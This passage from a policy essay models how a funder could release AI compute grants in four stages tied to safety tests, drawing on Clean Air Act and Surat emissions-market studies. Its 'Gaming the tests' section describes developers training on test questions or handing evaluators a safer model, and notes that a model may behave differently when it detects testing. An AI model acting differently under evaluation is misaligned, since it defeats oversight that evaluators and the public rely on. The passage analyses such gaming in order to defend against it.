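*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied when companies keep promises to police themselves, using data on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. The formula predicts the effect of watching the facilities themselves, because surveillance raises p. Watching competitors may help because a company then worries less about rivals gaining by cutting corners. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

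Facilities were also more likely to keep their promises if they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions, which is the opposite of what the formula would predict. Short and Toffel argue that companies also act on their sense of what is right, and that regulators' methods can strengthen or weaken this motive. A manager who volunteers a plan may think of it as the company's own, whereas one who writes it under threat may do just enough to satisfy the regulator.

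There may be another explanation, since regulators probably threaten facilities that are already in trouble, and those may be worse at keeping any promise. The study found that facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Because the study was not an experiment, it can't fully separate the effect of a threat from the reasons for making one.

The study also concludes that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement backed by penalties. A funder could act on both findings by checking every recipient in the same routine way, so that no company feels singled out. Nobody has tested whether this would preserve a company's own motives.

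### When the funder needs the recipient

A funder has the most reason to avoid punishing a recipient when it has no alternative. South Korea's ministry could drop Naver Cloud because it had four other teams. The ministry's next elimination should leave two, and expelling one over safety would then leave a single supplier. The US Defense Department suspended outside cybersecurity assessments partly because it wanted more companies to work for it.

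A funder can preserve its leverage by keeping a second recipient in the programme, though this means paying twice for similar work. It can also withhold only part of the grant, as Pasachoff suggests, but an official still has to decide on a penalty each time. A rule that fixes the penalty in advance leaves officials little to decide.

Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries*, tested a scheme with such a rule in Surat. Gujarat's pollution board had 318 coal-burning plants install devices that continuously measured the soot and dust from their chimneys. The researchers randomly assigned 162 of them to a market where each plant needed a permit for every kilogram it emitted, and left the others under the old limits.

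Most plants in the market paid a deposit of 200,000 rupees. After each period of four to six weeks, plants had another week to buy any permits they lacked. The board then took 200 rupees from a plant's deposit for each kilogram without a permit, and the plant had to top the deposit up. Bids for permits averaged less than 13 rupees per kilogram in the first period, so complying was far cheaper than paying the fine. The board also fined a couple of plants in that period, which showed the others it would apply the rule.

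Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time, whereas compliance with the old limits had been 66%. They also emitted 20–30% less than plants outside the market. But the automatic fines weren't the only change. Plants could also trade permits, and the overall limit was stricter than the old rules even before the board lowered it from 280 to 170 tons a month. The result is therefore evidence for the scheme as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the fines contributed.

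An earlier trial in the same programme gives clearer evidence about measurement, as the monitoring devices alone had no effect on emissions. Under the old rules, the board could penalise plants only on the basis of samples taken in person, so it could not punish a plant for what the device recorded. An AI funder that installs detailed monitoring without an agreed response to the data should not expect the monitoring to have much effect.

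*India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* reports that Gujarat is now setting up a second market, in Ahmedabad, so the board evidently considers the scheme practical.

If an automatic penalty is smaller than the cost of compliance, a company may treat it as a fee and carry on. Automatic penalties can also punish a company for something outside its control. In Surat, missing data raised a plant's assumed emissions even if an internet failure caused the gap. A funder could start by briefly pausing a company's computing time when a test is late, cancel part of the grant if the company still refuses the test, and reserve full withdrawal for fraud or repeated breaches. The first two steps could be automatic because a funder can easily establish whether a test took place, but fraud would still need a hearing.

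### A grant released in four parts

The invented company in the first section had a grant of 10 million and could carry out its safety plan for 500,000. Suppose that the funder now provides the same 10 million in public computing time, in four parts of 2.5 million each. It chooses and pays an evaluator, and the funding agreement names the tests that the company must undergo before it receives each part:

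1. Before the first part, the evaluator checks that the company can protect its model from theft and stop a training run.
2. Before the second, the evaluator tests the latest saved version of the model for the dangerous abilities listed in the plan.
3. Before the third, the evaluator repeats those tests and checks that the company has responded to earlier results as its plan promised.
4. Before the fourth, the evaluator does the same again and has the company demonstrate how it would block or delay a release.

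The company receives the next part of its computing time as long as it takes the precautions its plan requires, even if the evaluator finds that the model can help with a serious cyberattack. If the company needed a reassuring score, it would have a reason to hide dangerous abilities or avoid looking for them.

Suppose the company gains nothing from following the plan (B is zero in the formula) and spreads the 500,000 cost evenly, so ignoring the plan during one part saves 125,000.

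An evaluator who checks every time might raise p, the chance of detecting a breach, from the lax funder's 2% to 90%. The chance that a detected breach is punished, q, might rise from 5% to 90%, because the next part of the money is withheld unless an official releases it. The loss from punishment, L, falls from 10 million to 2.5 million, because only that next part is at stake.

| Arrangement | p | q | L | Expected loss | Saving from ignoring the plan |
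|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grant, lax funder | 2% | 5% | 10 million | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Four parts, during any of the first three | 90% | 90% | 2.5 million | 2.025 million | 125,000 |
| Four parts, during the last | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 125,000 |
| Four parts, during the last, with a deposit | 90% | 90% | 500,000 | 405,000 | 125,000 |

For the first three parts, the expected loss is about 16 times the saving, so it would exceed what the company saves even if the funder often failed to enforce the rule. If officials overrode the rule nine times out of ten, for example, q would be 10% and the expected loss would be 225,000.

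Most companies would fix the breach and receive the computing time late, so they would lose only what the delay costs them. If a month's delay costs the company 300,000 in idle staff, the expected loss is 243,000, which is still nearly twice the saving.

The last part of the plan is harder to enforce because the funder has nothing left to withhold except future grants. A deposit of 500,000, returned after tests on the finished model, would restore the incentive to comply. A start-up without that much cash could instead have some of its computing time withheld until after the tests, if it needs that time to run the finished model.

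However, the deposit may be too small to enforce the plan's most important promise. If the final tests reveal a danger and the plan requires a delay that would cost the company 5 million, an expected loss of 405,000 won't stop the company from releasing the model. Staged funding works well for enforcing relatively cheap duties, such as testing and security, but much less well for stopping the release of a valuable finished model, unless the company badly wants another grant.

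### What the tests would cost

Suppose each round of testing costs 100,000 in staff and computing, and a second evaluator repeats one round in five on average, as in Gujarat. Four rounds would then cost 480,000, or almost 5% of the grant. The funder would spend nearly as much on checking as the company spends on its safety plan.

Delays could cost even more. If the grant covers a year, each week of idle processors wastes about 190,000, and three one-week pauses between the parts would waste nearly 580,000. The evaluator could avoid most of this waste by starting each round while the company still had a few weeks of computing time left.

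Testing also isn't much cheaper for smaller grants. The same four rounds would cost almost as much as a 500,000 grant, which strengthens the case for exempting most small projects.

A funder that mainly wanted to deter breaches could save money by testing a random quarter of the rounds and releasing the other parts automatically. That would reduce p to 22.5% and the average cost of testing to 120,000. A company that breached its plan would still expect to lose about 506,000 during the first three parts, four times what it would save. But the evaluator would miss dangerous abilities in the untested rounds that even an honest company had overlooked.

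### Gaming the tests

A developer could train its model on the test questions, or give the evaluator a safer version than it intends to release. Gujarat's auditors had a similar problem because they arranged visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly for the day.

When a model is on a public computing centre's machines, the evaluator can copy a saved version directly instead of relying on the company to supply it. The evaluator can also keep some test questions secret and vary the test dates. As in Surat, the rules should penalize missing data, so that a company gains nothing by refusing a test or losing the results.

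None of this prevents a company from taking the finished model elsewhere and altering it. The agreement should cover later versions of the model, but the funder would be much less likely to discover a breach once the model had left the funder's machines. A model may also behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested.

### Measuring safety

A more serious objection is that safety is harder to measure than emissions. Two competent engineers who sample the same chimney under the same conditions should get similar results, so Duflo and colleagues could reward auditors for accuracy. AI evaluators can repeat a test on the same saved model to check whether a colleague reported the result honestly, but repeating the test doesn't show whether it measures the danger that matters. An evaluator could honestly report that a model failed to design a weapon when a more skilled user would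 have gotten it to succeed.

The conditions for releasing each part of the funding should therefore rely mainly on steps that an outsider can observe. An evaluator can try to copy the model's weights without permission, ask staff to stop a training run, or check whether the company limited access after a worrying result. These tests would not show that the company had thought of every way its model could cause a disaster. A funder that pays only for measurable precautions may also encourage the company to neglect others.

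### When companies can buy their own processors

A company can also refuse public computing and rent processors privately. If it does this halfway through a grant, losing the next part costs it roughly the price of the same processors elsewhere, plus the cost of moving. The 2.5 million in the example is still a real loss. But a company that finds the conditions too expensive will not apply.

Large companies have little reason to accept much inconvenience for public computing time. The biggest allocation in Britain's open access call was 1.4 million GPU hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is worth $4.2 million, or about three days' revenue for the smallest company that California counts as a large frontier developer. Delaying an important model by a month to obtain it would make no sense for such a company.

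Funders have more leverage over universities, start-ups and companies that can't get enough processors at any price. The Korean teams also wanted official recognition as builders of a national model, which they could not buy from a cloud provider. If processors become scarce, public computing will be worth more than its usual price and the conditions on it will have more force. Both its value and the force of the conditions will fall if processors become cheap.

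A recipient could also use public processors for its harmless work and private ones for everything else. To prevent this, the conditions would have to cover any model the company trains even partly on public machines. Such broad conditions would discourage some applicants, probably the least careful first. Funding conditions therefore can't replace a general law for developers that don't need the money.

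### Political demands on the same money

A government that can lock a company's processors over a missed safety test can also use that power against companies whose politics it dislikes. The American government has already required AI vendors to follow its rules on ideological neutrality, and the Defense Department excluded Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on how its models could be used. Staged funding would give officials four chances to make such demands during a single grant.

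A company also has less incentive to follow the plan if it might lose its funding anyway. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that a new minister will cancel the next part of its funding whatever it does. Following the plan then protects that money in only 60% of cases, so L is effectively 1.5 million instead of 2.5 million. The expected loss from ignoring the plan falls to about 1.2 million, which still exceeds the cost of following it in this example but would not if the plan cost much more. A political demand that contradicts the plan does more damage, because the company must then break one condition to satisfy the other.

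The funding agreement can reduce the risk by listing the tests in advance and allowing only an evaluator's published report to block the next part of the grant. A court or independent tribunal could hear appeals within a few weeks, so that an official couldn't win by making the company wait. The evaluator would also need protection, such as a fixed term and a budget that the ministry can't cut after an unwelcome report. Governments may resist these limits because many funders like to keep the right to end a grant whenever they choose.
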